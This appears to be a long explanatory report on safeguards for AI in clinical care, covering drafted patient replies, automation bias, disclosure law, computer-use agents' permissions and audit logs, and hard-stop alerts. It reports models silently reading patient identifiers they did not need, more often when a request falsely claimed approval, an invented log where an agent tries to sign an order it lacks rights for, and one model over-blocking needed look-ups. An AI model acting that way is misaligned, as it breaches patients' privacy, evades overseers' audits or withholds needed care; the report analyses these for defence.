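*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports the later Stanford data. A second language model checked the 1,570 drafts for errors and flagged 307. A physician reviewed 100 of the 1,570 and found errors in 57, but the team had chosen half of those 100 because software had flagged them, so 57 per cent is not the error rate of ordinary drafts.

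The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians had used and 0.69 among those they had discarded. Deciding whether to use a draft or write from scratch is therefore itself a check, which Biro's simulation may not have captured. Clinicians seemed to reject drafts that used the wrong name, mixed in another patient's data or failed to answer the question. Some subtler errors, such as a missing instruction to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. That fits the simulation, but the largest such difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts among 132.

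### How many wrong messages go out

The number of wrong messages that clinicians send can be written as a product:

W = N × e × m

N is the number of replies that start from a draft, e is the share of those drafts that contain a serious error, and m is the share of those errors that the clinician misses. Suppose a group of clinics sends 10,000 replies a month and starts a fifth of them from drafts, so N is 2,000. Assume that 5 per cent of these drafts are seriously wrong. This rate is an assumption for illustration, because no field study described here gives a reliable one. With the miss rate from Biro's simulation:

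W = 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.666 ≈ 67 wrong messages a month

If the software could also send messages without a clinician, and sent A of them a month with the same error rate, the monthly total of wrong messages would be N × e × m + A × e. The barrier sets A to zero, so the AI never writes to a patient on its own. It does not change the first term, so clinicians still approve and send the 67 wrong messages.

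Clinician review stopped about 33 of the 100 wrong messages that patients would have received if the software had sent the same 2,000 drafts unreviewed.

| Assumed draft error rate | Wrong drafts | Wrong messages sent at the measured miss rate | Wrong messages sent if clinicians missed half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 per cent | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 10 per cent | 200 | 133 | 67 |

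Halving the draft error rate prevents as many wrong messages as halving the rate at which clinicians miss errors, provided that neither rate affects the other. Better drafts probably do make clinicians less watchful. But if clinicians already miss two-thirds of errors, cutting the draft error rate by more than a third would reduce the number of wrong messages sent even if clinicians stopped reading the drafts and missed every error. Improving the drafts is therefore safer than people who worry about complacency may think.

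The product counts a misspelt drug name and a missed ketoacidosis equally, and it leaves out errors in the 8,000 replies that clinicians write themselves. Those errors are also significant. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways, which included writing from scratch and starting from an editable AI draft. Other doctors from the group rated the answers without knowing how each had been written. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, against seven of those that began as drafts. The answers that began as drafts were also more accurate and complete. The questions were general and needed no chart, which suits a language model, but the result shows that banning drafts could also harm patients.

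### Measuring automation bias

Researchers measure automation bias in several ways, and the result can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 (35 per cent) of the 48 decisions in which they had started out right and the AI was wrong. Those 17 cases were about 2 per cent of all 736 decisions in the study.

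The narrower denominator is more informative for a safety case because it shows how well the human check works when the software is wrong. The miss rate in the formula uses this denominator. Neither method works directly for drafted replies, because a clinician who sees the draft on opening the message never records an independent answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the drafts, since they then know in advance what the clinician should change.

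Time pressure did not make the pathologists defer to the AI more often, but it seems to have made their errors larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes automation bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about. If that is right, a reminder to read carefully will do little to help a doctor who still has sixty messages to answer.

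### Aids for the person who checks

A common proposal is to show the source beside each claim, so that "your potassium was normal" appears next to the laboratory result. Chanda and colleagues tested a similar design with 46 physicians and a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answers.

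Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The sources were informative, since the assistant was right far more often when the physicians found a source that supported its answer. But the sources also made the assistant's errors more persuasive. Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. These groups are small, and harder questions may explain part of the gap. Every physician saw the sources, so the study cannot show how they would have done without them.

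*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis on the screen.

Links to sources also cannot reveal what a drafted patient message leaves out, and the worst drafts in Biro's simulation failed because of omissions. If a reply to a woman with a swollen calf recommends rest and raising the leg, every sentence may be true and correctly linked to a source, but the links would not reveal that the reply should have told her to get urgent care.

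Software that marks doubtful passages could in principle catch omissions too. The checker at Stanford compares each draft with up to five similar past messages and the replies that clinicians sent. It labels any errors it finds with one or more of 59 codes. In a test on 100 drafts, it found 58 per cent of the specific errors that the physician had labelled, and 44 per cent of its labels matched the physician's. Without the past examples, it found 29 per cent of the errors, and 23 per cent of its labels matched.

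As a rough illustration, suppose the checker found 58 of the 100 wrong drafts in the example above and clinicians corrected every one. If they still missed two-thirds of the other 42, the number of wrong messages would fall from 67 to 28. If they stopped checking unmarked drafts altogether, it would still fall, to 42. Both figures assume that clinicians act on every correct warning. With more false warnings than correct ones, clinicians might soon dismiss them all. Chen and colleagues found that the checker often called clear instructions ambiguous and overlooked violations of the clinic's own procedures, some of them unwritten.

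Another idea is to disable the Send button until the clinician has edited the draft. The simulation gives little reason to expect this to work, because several physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. When the ophthalmologists edited drafts directly, they mostly shortened them. They also told the researchers that they left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong". One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the shower or bath, but he left the draft's advice of one week unchanged.

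Asking for a reason might work better before the clinician sees the draft. For the woman with the swollen calf, the clinician could be required to choose between "urgent" and "can wait" before seeing the proposed reply. The clinician would then form a judgement without the draft's influence, and the hospital could compare that judgement with the draft. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer first to measure reliance, but did not test whether this improves the final answer.

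The record system can easily measure reading time by logging when a clinician opens a message and when they send the reply. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that approving an AI's order in under five seconds is not meaningful oversight. It recommends setting an expected review time and tracking how often people override the AI, because a rate near zero may mean that clinicians are approving everything. The advice is sensible, but the handbook reports no trial of it. Forcing clinicians to wait thirty seconds would do little to improve review, because they could spend most of that time looking at something else.

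Planting test errors is the most direct way for a hospital to learn its own miss rate. The hospital would insert a few faulty drafts each month, and the server would hold back any reply to those messages until someone had checked it. With 20 planted errors a month, a hospital would have 120 after half a year, enough to estimate a miss rate near two-thirds to within about eight percentage points. Occasional errors might also keep clinicians alert, since a long run of sound drafts makes them careless. However, holding a reply delays the patient's answer, and clinicians may resent being tested this way while they are trying to finish their work. Neither Biro's simulation nor the field studies above tested this in live care, so its effect on vigilance is a guess.

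### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Clinicians adopted these tools to get through their inboxes faster, and every added check reduces the time saved. In the cataract study, doctors took 52 seconds to answer from scratch and 28 seconds on average with an editable draft. But they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, taking 50 seconds on each, compared with about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone. Nearly all the time saved therefore came from drafts that the doctors accepted unchanged.

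Drafts that need a lot of changes may even slow clinicians down. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Three small language models without special training drafted replies to 300 real patient messages. On average, a clinician could keep 7 per cent of the draft, and the draft contained 26 per cent of the clinician's reply. After the models were trained on 144,000 past conversations, the figures were 15 and 16 per cent.

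These figures make the drafts look worse than they are, because two good doctors would also write different replies and because the study measured matching content rather than time. The study also found that the models struggled to ask patients for more information. This matters for safety, because the right reply to a message about a swollen calf may begin by asking whether the patient is short of breath. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the team, said in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that editing 75 per cent of a message may take more effort than writing it from scratch. Even so, he does not expect a portal to answer patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

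The objection therefore holds for checks on every message. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the New York saving at about 20 seconds per message. For 2,000 drafts a month, that is about 11 hours, and a 20-second check on each draft would use up all of it. If only messages that mention a new symptom were checked, and these made up a fifth of the total, the checks would take a little over two hours a month.

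Hospitals can also save time without weakening any check. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80 per cent that never received a reply. Leaving those out would spare clinicians a good deal of reading. The Stanford pilot reduced strain without saving time, so a slower, more careful review might still leave clinicians better off than before, although nobody has shown this.

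### California's disclaimer and the reviewed message

A California law, AB 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. It applies to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. Each such message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message.

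Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) explains that the review must happen before the message is sent, so checking a sample the next morning would not count. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* notes that facilities that break the law risk fines and action against their licences, and that physicians risk discipline.

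Under AB 3030, a clinic may let software answer a clinical question without any review, provided that the message carries the disclaimer and the contact details. Other laws may still apply, including device law, under which it matters whether a clinician can independently check what the software recommends.

Because a licensed provider must have "read and reviewed" the message, the exemption does not cover a draft that a physician sends unopened or one that only an office clerk has read. But it sets no minimum review time, does not require an edit, and applies even if the reviewer misses errors. A physician who read the draft about the child's "stomach bug", found it plausible and sent it would qualify. The parents would receive wrong advice under the physician's name, with no sign that software had written it.

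The rule reasonably gives clinics an incentive to have someone read the messages, and a clinician who has really revised a reply is its author in the ordinary sense. Labeling every message might also teach patients to ignore labels. But the exemption depends only on whether a message was reviewed, and the studies suggest that the quality of review varies a great deal.

A clinic can keep the disclaimer even when the law does not require it. Hu and colleagues describe a survey in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee liked AI-written replies slightly less when they knew about the AI, but still preferred them to human ones. They favoured the shortest disclaimer. For the woman with the swollen calf, a line saying that AI helped draft the reply and giving a number to call if she gets worse would have little downside, and it might prompt her to question bad advice that her doctor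 had missed.

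## Agents that use the clinician's screen, and what the log records

A scribe or an inbox tool usually reaches the medical record through a connection built for it. A computer-use agent is an AI system that clicks and types on ordinary screens as a member of staff would, so it doesn't need such a connection. A single agent can therefore draft an order, a note and a reply, then continue on an insurer's website. It also needs no access token, so the token scopes that keep other software from placing orders may not limit it.

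### OpenAI's agents for healthcare

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agents of this kind for medical work. The demonstration in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) starts with a patient's message and ends with a request to an insurer to authorise an MRI scan. The agent prepares the order for the scan, a note and a reply to the patient, and leaves all three for a person to review.

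The insurance request shows why hospitals want such agents. The facts an insurer asks for may already be in the patient's record, but a staff member has to find them and type them into a separate portal before the patient can have the scan. Pearl Health, which works with independent medical practices across the United States, became interested in computer-use agents because its practices may use any vendor's record system and each integration is complex. An agent that can use a screen can start work without an integration.

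OpenAI's partners include Cigna Healthcare, CVS Health, and the AI scribe makers Abridge and Ambience. Individual clinicians can also use the agents through ChatGPT for Clinicians, so a hospital may need rules for agents it did not install.

Organisations can configure what an agent may access and which approvals it needs, and can keep audit logs. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* describes similar controls for business customers of an OpenAI model launched in September. These customers can restrict the agent to approved websites and desktop applications, limit uploads and downloads, and set when a person must confirm a consequential action. Enterprise access was off by default at launch, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults. OpenAI's earlier *Operator System Card*, on an agent previewed in January 2025, also listed prompts "before critical actions"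 among its safeguards.

In OpenAI's own evaluation of the healthcare agents, raters judged 99 per cent of 325 tasks clinically safe and found the work very or extremely helpful in 93 per cent of 646 assessments. About three tasks were therefore not rated safe. Even if the 325 were a random sample of hospital work, the true share of unsafe tasks could be as high as about 2.7 per cent. There were about twice as many helpfulness assessments as tasks, so raters may have assessed the same tasks twice, which would make the 646 assessments weaker evidence than assessments of 646 separate tasks.

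These results are not independent, because OpenAI sells the agents and decided what to publish. The company works with hundreds of physicians who help train and evaluate its health features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. In an earlier evaluation, physicians rated 99.1 per cent of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected records. Doctors who work with a company can judge its product honestly, but their ratings depend on which tasks they see and what they are asked. The results would be more convincing if outside clinicians chose the tasks from their own hospitals and rated the work without knowing whether an agent or a colleague had done it.

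Such ratings also go out of date quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a new version of its main model on 17 November, one day after the healthcare announcement. A hospital that switches models cannot assume the old results still hold.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An OpenAI developer guide describes a setup in which the model sends code to operate a desktop or browser, for example by moving the mouse or typing. A program that the customer runs, called the runtime, executes the code and sends text or a screenshot back to the model, which decides on the next step. According to the guide, the runtime must limit what it executes and "apply your permission rules".

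A rule such as "ask the doctor before signing an order" is therefore applied by the agent's software, because the medical record system receives only clicks and keystrokes. Cyberdesk, which sells such agents, notes in *What reliable EHR automation needs from an AI desktop agent* (2026) that tasks in a record system often start after a user or a machine has logged in. If the login is a doctor's, the agent has all the doctor's rights. The server checks the doctor's permissions, so it lets the agent sign an MRI order if the doctor is allowed to.

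This puts the barrier much lower in the ranking of safeguards. The server refuses an order from an AI with a read-only token, but it would accept one from an agent in a doctor's session, where only the agent's own software prevents the order. If the rule is just an instruction to the model, the model may break it by misreading the screen once. If the runtime enforces the rule, it has to recognise every button that signs, files or sends, in a record system that another company can redesign at any time. A hospital that relies on this arrangement needs to retest it after every update to the record system, the runtime or the model. An administrator who can turn on an approval requirement can usually turn it off, so the hospital also needs to restrict and log changes to the approval settings.

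The approval screen should show the order as it appears in the record. If the agent instead asks "Submit the MRI order?" and summarises the order in its own words, the doctor is approving the summary, which may differ from what the agent typed.

Even when an agent shares a doctor's login and works in an open session, the server can prevent it from completing a signature by requiring a fresh credential at the moment of signing, as American rules do for controlled drugs, provided that only the doctor has that credential.

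### A separate account that cannot sign

The alternative is to give the agent its own account in the medical record. The agent can then read what the task requires and create drafts, but it has no permission to sign, file or send. The record also marks each session with the person the agent is working for, so that an entry reads "Agent 3, for Dr Marsh" and not "Dr Marsh".

The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard, published in 2020, calls the two arrangements impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the server cannot distinguish a program acting for a user from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and its token names both the program and the person it represents, so the server can apply different rules to each. A screen-based agent may never handle such a token, but the record can make the same distinction when the agent logs in.

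Hospitals already do something similar for people. Medical assistants and students often have accounts that let them prepare orders for a doctor to sign, and hospitals don't give them the doctor's password just to save time.

This is a permission restriction, and it can fail in the same ways as a read-only token. To guard against those failures, the hospital has to meet four requirements:

- The agent runs on its own desktop, where no clinician logs in.
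- Its rights never exceed those of the person it acts for.
- The delegation ends with the task or the shift, and at once if that person leaves the organisation.
- The server refuses any request from the account to sign, file or send, and the hospital confirms this in a test copy of the record.

On the day it announced the agents, OpenAI also announced plugins that work across healthcare software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A hospital that used both would have to check both routes into the record in the same way, since a limit on the agent's account may not cover a plugin's connection.

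The separate account only works if the vendor of the record system offers a suitable role. The doctor also has to open each draft in her own session, which takes longer than pressing "approve" in the agent's window. These drawbacks may tempt a practice with three doctors and no IT department to use a shared login.

It also does not solve the problem of the insurer's portal, because the hospital cannot create a drafting role in another company's website. Unless the insurer offers one, the safest arrangement is for the agent to fill in the form and a staff member to submit it.

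Submitting that form may not need to be a human-only action. A wrong request can lead to a refusal or misinform the insurer, but staff can usually correct and resend it, and no nurse or pharmacist acts on it. Meanwhile the patient waits for the scan. A hospital that has measured its agent's errors on these forms could reasonably let the agent submit routine ones and check a sample afterwards. This reasoning would not apply to the MRI order itself, because other people act on it.

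### What the rules require of a log

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to give each user a unique name or number, so that they can identify and track what that user does. Access to electronic patient data must be limited to the people or software programs that have been granted it, so the rule already contemplates software with access rights of its own. A separate provision on audit controls requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding such data, and another requires regular review of the records. (The European Union has its own logging duties for some AI systems.)

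The rule does not list the fields a log must contain. A hospital's log could record the account behind every order without showing which orders an AI drafted. If an agent works under a doctor's login, the unique identifier no longer shows whether the doctor or the agent acted, which seems to defeat its purpose.

The FHIR data standard has two kinds of record for tracking what people and programs do. An AuditEvent is a security log entry. It describes what happened and when, which people or programs took part, which of them initiated the action, what data was involved and whether the action succeeded. It can cover reading data as well as writing it. A Provenance record describes where a piece of content, such as an order, came from. It can name the program that produced the order, the person the program acted for and the sources it used, and it can carry a digital signature.

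The system that handles a request typically writes the AuditEvent, whereas the application that creates the content typically prepares the Provenance record. An AuditEvent from the medical record's server is therefore better evidence about an AI component than a Provenance record, because the component has no control over what the server writes. But the server can only record the identity it was given, so if the agent logged in as Dr Marsh, the AuditEvent will name Dr Marsh, however carefully the hospital protects the log.

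To show that a person took a human-only action, the log needs more than a name and a time.

| What the log needs | Where FHIR can hold it |
|---|---|
| The draft as the AI left it | A saved version of the order, which Provenance can name as a source |
| The model and its version | A Device record, which Provenance can name as the author of the draft |
| What the screen displayed | AuditEvent can list the data shown, but has no dedicated field for the layout |
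| When the person opened the draft | An AuditEvent for the reading |
| What the person changed | Successive versions of the order, each with its own Provenance |
| Who signed | Both AuditEvent and Provenance |
| Which credential they used | Provenance can hold a digital signature, but neither record has a dedicated field for a password or fingerprint check |

If FHIR has no dedicated field for a piece of information, the hospital and its vendors have to agree on where to put it. Otherwise each product will record it differently or leave it out.

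### One order, line by line

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic that her left knee has been locking since a fall. Dr Marsh's agent, logged in under its own account, prepares an order for a scan. The following log is invented.

| Line | Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Agent 3, for Dr Marsh | Read the patient's message and last clinic note; task: prepare imaging order |
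| 2 | 09:14:40 | Agent 3, for Dr Marsh | Created draft, version 1: MRI of right knee; model 4.1, instructions 12 |
| 3 | 09:14:43 | Agent 3, for Dr Marsh | Requested activation; server refused, no signing right |
| 4 | 11:32:10 | Dr Marsh | Opened version 1; shown: order and message; not shown: list of implants |
| 5 | 11:32:48 | Dr Marsh | Changed "right knee" to "left knee", creating version 2 |
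| 6 | 11:33:05 | Dr Marsh | Signed version 2 with password and fingerprint |
| 7 | 11:33:06 | Record server | Activated version 2 and sent it to radiology |

Line 1 records what data the agent read and why, so a reviewer can judge whether the agent needed the clinic note.

Line 2 records the AI's proposal as it was before anyone edited it, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. If the hospital later found that this combination often confused left and right, it could search for every other draft made with the same versions.

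The refusal in line 3 deserves the most attention from the system's operators. The barrier worked and no harm followed, but the agent should not have tried to activate an order. A log that recorded only successful actions would hide this fault, much as the interlocks on the Therac-20 hid its software bug.

Line 4 shows that the draft was pending for more than two hours, which would be a drawback of the human check if the scan were urgent. It also records what was on the screen, which did not include the list of implants. An MRI scanner's magnet can be dangerous for people with certain pacemakers or metal implants. Dr Marsh may know that her patient has none, and radiology staff normally ask again before a scan, but the log doesn't show that she checked.

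The correction in line 5 is the best evidence in the log that a person read the order, because it fixes an error she could have found only by comparing the draft with the message or remembering the patient. But it doesn't prove that she checked the rest, since physicians in Biro's simulation edited faulty drafts without removing the dangerous part.

Line 6 ties the signature to version 2 of the order. If line 6 named only the order, nobody could later prove which knee she had approved. The credential makes it more likely that the signer was Dr Marsh, provided she has not shared it. In line 7, the server activates the order after the signature and sends the same version to radiology.

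Together, the lines are good evidence that someone with Dr Marsh's credentials opened, corrected and signed the draft within 55 seconds. They don't show whether she considered if the patient needed a scan at all.

If the agent had worked under Dr Marsh's login, the first six lines would all carry her name. Line 3 would also differ, because the server would have found a valid signing right and, unless it required a fresh credential, activated an order for the wrong knee at 09:14. An investigator would have concluded from the log that Dr Marsh had ordered it.

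A hospital that uses a computer-use agent will probably have two logs, one from the health record system and one from the agent. The agent's log may include steps that the other lacks, such as sending images to the model. Matching entries between the two requires synchronised clocks and a shared task number. Neither the agent nor the clinicians whose work the agent's log covers should be able to change that log.

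Storing the version of each item displayed takes less space and exposes less patient data than keeping an image of every screen, and the hospital can reconstruct most of the screen from those records. Images would settle what the doctor saw, but they would be a second copy of the patient's data, which the hospital would have to protect and eventually delete. Clinicians may object, with some reason, if managers use the opening and signing times to judge how fast they work.

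### Data the agent read and never mentioned

A log is also the only reliable way to learn what an agent has read. Someone who checks the finished MRI order can see whether it names the right knee, but not whether the agent read the patient's address and insurance number.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often language models retrieve patient identifiers without revealing them in their answers. They gave five models three tools for reading the records of 100 synthetic patients. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers removed. The third returned names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other identifiers, and its description limited its use to tasks that required them. Each identifier was a made-up value that the researchers could search for in the model's final answer. They counted a case as silent access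 if the model called the third tool and none of those values appeared in the answer.

Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions or staging kidney disease, needed no identifiers. The researchers varied the wording of the requests and the strictness of the privacy instructions, and ran 374,000 trials in all. One version of the request simply stated the task, while the other six put some kind of pressure on the model, for instance by claiming urgency. Three of the models often looked up identifiers they did not need:

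| Model | Trials with an unneeded look-up | Trials with silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

These figures exclude trials in which the instructions told the model to gather everything it could. They still overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because most requests applied pressure. When the request was plain, the three models looked up identifiers in 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of trials, and there was no silent access when the instructions included a privacy rule.

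The three models did worst when a request claimed, without proof, that access had already been approved, looking up identifiers in 43 to 76 per cent of trials. Approval must therefore come from a system that can verify it, never from the text of a request.

Under the strictest written policy, unneeded look-ups fell to between 1.3 and 6.7 per cent. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed 48 to 93 per cent of these look-ups, because the answers gave no sign of them. The extra data did not clearly improve the answers, although the scoring was too rough to rule out a small benefit.

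The other two models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up identifiers it did not need. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9 per cent of trials when told to gather everything and in 0.51 per cent when given no privacy instruction, but never when it was given one. Lee and colleagues ran these two models only with the original wording and with different reasoning settings, so the comparison between models is tentative. Claude Opus 4.8 was also sometimes too cautious, and under one of the privacy instructions it failed to make 15.4 per cent of the look-ups that other tasks required, such as confirming a patient's date of birth.

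Lee and colleagues then tested a gate that approves or blocks each look-up before it happens. They applied three versions of the gate to the same 5,188 look-ups, all proposed by DeepSeek V4 Pro under the strictest policy.

| Who or what decided | Unneeded look-ups allowed, out of 1,356 | Needed look-ups blocked, out of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 12 | 48 |
| A different model, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
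| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule could not make mistakes because it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so a gate in a hospital would probably make more mistakes. The results still favour the simplest solution, which is to withhold the tool when the hospital knows that a task needs no identifiers, without using a second model to supervise the first.

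That is also the researchers' first proposal. They would keep written privacy instructions as a second layer and add a gate where software has to infer a request's purpose from free text. Access logs should record each of the agent's look-ups with its purpose and task, as line 1 of the invented log does. The study depended on the same idea, because the researchers could detect silent access only by linking each look-up to the answer that followed. It did not test hospital logs.

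Unneeded access may still be lawful. HIPAA generally limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary, but it exempts treatment. Lee and colleagues treat their test of each look-up as a stricter rule that a hospital might choose for software. The trials also used artificial tools that clearly separated identifiers from clinical facts, while real clinic notes mix them.

That line is even harder to draw for computer-use agents. A hospital can withhold a tool that returns addresses, but an agent that looks at a chart reads whatever the page displays. Many record systems show the patient's name and date of birth at the top of every page. To limit what the agent reads, the hospital would need to give the agent's account a view of the chart that leaves out unneeded details. Without that view, the log can show which pages the agent opened but not which details on them it used.

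Any such limit will sometimes block data that a patient's care requires, as the second model's gate did 22 times. Lee and colleagues therefore want an override for blocked look-ups, in which someone attests to the need and the log records it. They warn that staff may look for a workaround if they have no legitimate way past a hard block.

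## Overriding: when software may block a clinician

A gate like the one that blocks an agent's look-up can also block a doctor. Reserving an action to humans does not settle whether software should be able to stop them from taking it. If an AI cannot order a drug but can stop a doctor from ordering it, the AI still has a large influence on the patient's treatment. Hospitals already give this power to much simpler programs through the hard stop, an alert that prevents a clinician from continuing unless a stated condition is met.

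### The trial that an ethics board stopped

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hard stop in a randomised trial published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom counts this among the "very, very few" drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

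*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert worked. If a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could override the alert by phoning the hospital pharmacy. The only way to override it on the screen was to enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The alert followed a fixed rule about two drugs and used no learned model, so the trial is evidence of how a block affects care but did not test how well an AI would choose what to block.

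The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals and analysed 1,971 of them. The control group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed the two drugs together.

| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (for the control group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
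| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2 per cent) | 20 (13.5 per cent) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 | 128 |

The researchers wanted clinicians not to reorder, and the hard stop made this about four times as common. It cut the proportion who reordered by about half, from 86.5 to 42.8 per cent. Strom and Schinnar also write that clinicians who saw the alert were 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but that figure fits the drop in the odds of reordering, not the proportion. The alert worked best in its first three months and became steadily less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

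Under this crude measure, a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed gave the desired response, while one who stopped the antibiotic and promptly reordered warfarin, as the alert advised, may have counted as a failure. This could matter because HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that the reordered drug was warfarin in 78 of the 83 cases.

The researchers checked every month for treatment that the alert had delayed or stopped by mistake, and they found four patients:

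- one waited three days for the antibiotic
- one, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as protection against infection
- two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days

The alerts involved only 52 patients, so the block disrupted treatment for about one in 13. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical because it was sure the alert would work and worried about the patients whose doctors would not get it.

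Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians got distracted and never called the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. In an accompanying editorial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that going without the antibiotic was more dangerous for these patients than taking both drugs. Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not establish how many patients bled after taking both drugs.

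The trial also shows a limit of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, which rely on someone soon reporting a mistaken refusal. In the trial, a refused order could leave a sick patient without a drug for up to three days. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the system send every blocked order straight to the pharmacist, rather than relying on a busy resident to remember to call.

### Other studies of hard stops and alerts

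*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed hard stops, which are alerts that either prevent an action or require a third party to lift the block. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, the review covered 32 articles. Eleven of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops also did better in three of four direct comparisons with alerts that clinicians could dismiss by giving a reason. But no study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events, the comparison that Strom's trial makes most pressing.

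Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. In one study, they avoided a note template that forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. A false entry can mislead everyone who later reads the chart, so a block that leads to one may do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

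*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, and 58 of them found that prescribing improved. Randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than studies with weaker designs (50 of 56). Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and 7 of those found a benefit. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, benefits and harms usually appear in different studies, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

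### What an override rate can hide

Most alerts are much easier to get past than the one in Philadelphia. Across the 23 studies in Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. A rate of 90 per cent sounds alarming, but it could mean that the alerts are bad or that nobody reads them. The rate can be written as

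R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of alerts that are right for the patient, a is the share of right alerts that clinicians override, and b is the share of wrong alerts that they override.

If a tenth of a hospital's alerts are right and clinicians accept exactly those, then p is 0.1, a is 0, b is 1, and R is 0.9. If nine-tenths of a second hospital's alerts are right and clinicians dismiss nine alerts in ten without reading them, then p, a and b are all 0.9, and R is again 0.9. Clinicians dismiss no correct alerts in the first hospital, but in the second they dismiss 810 correct alerts for every 1,000 issued.

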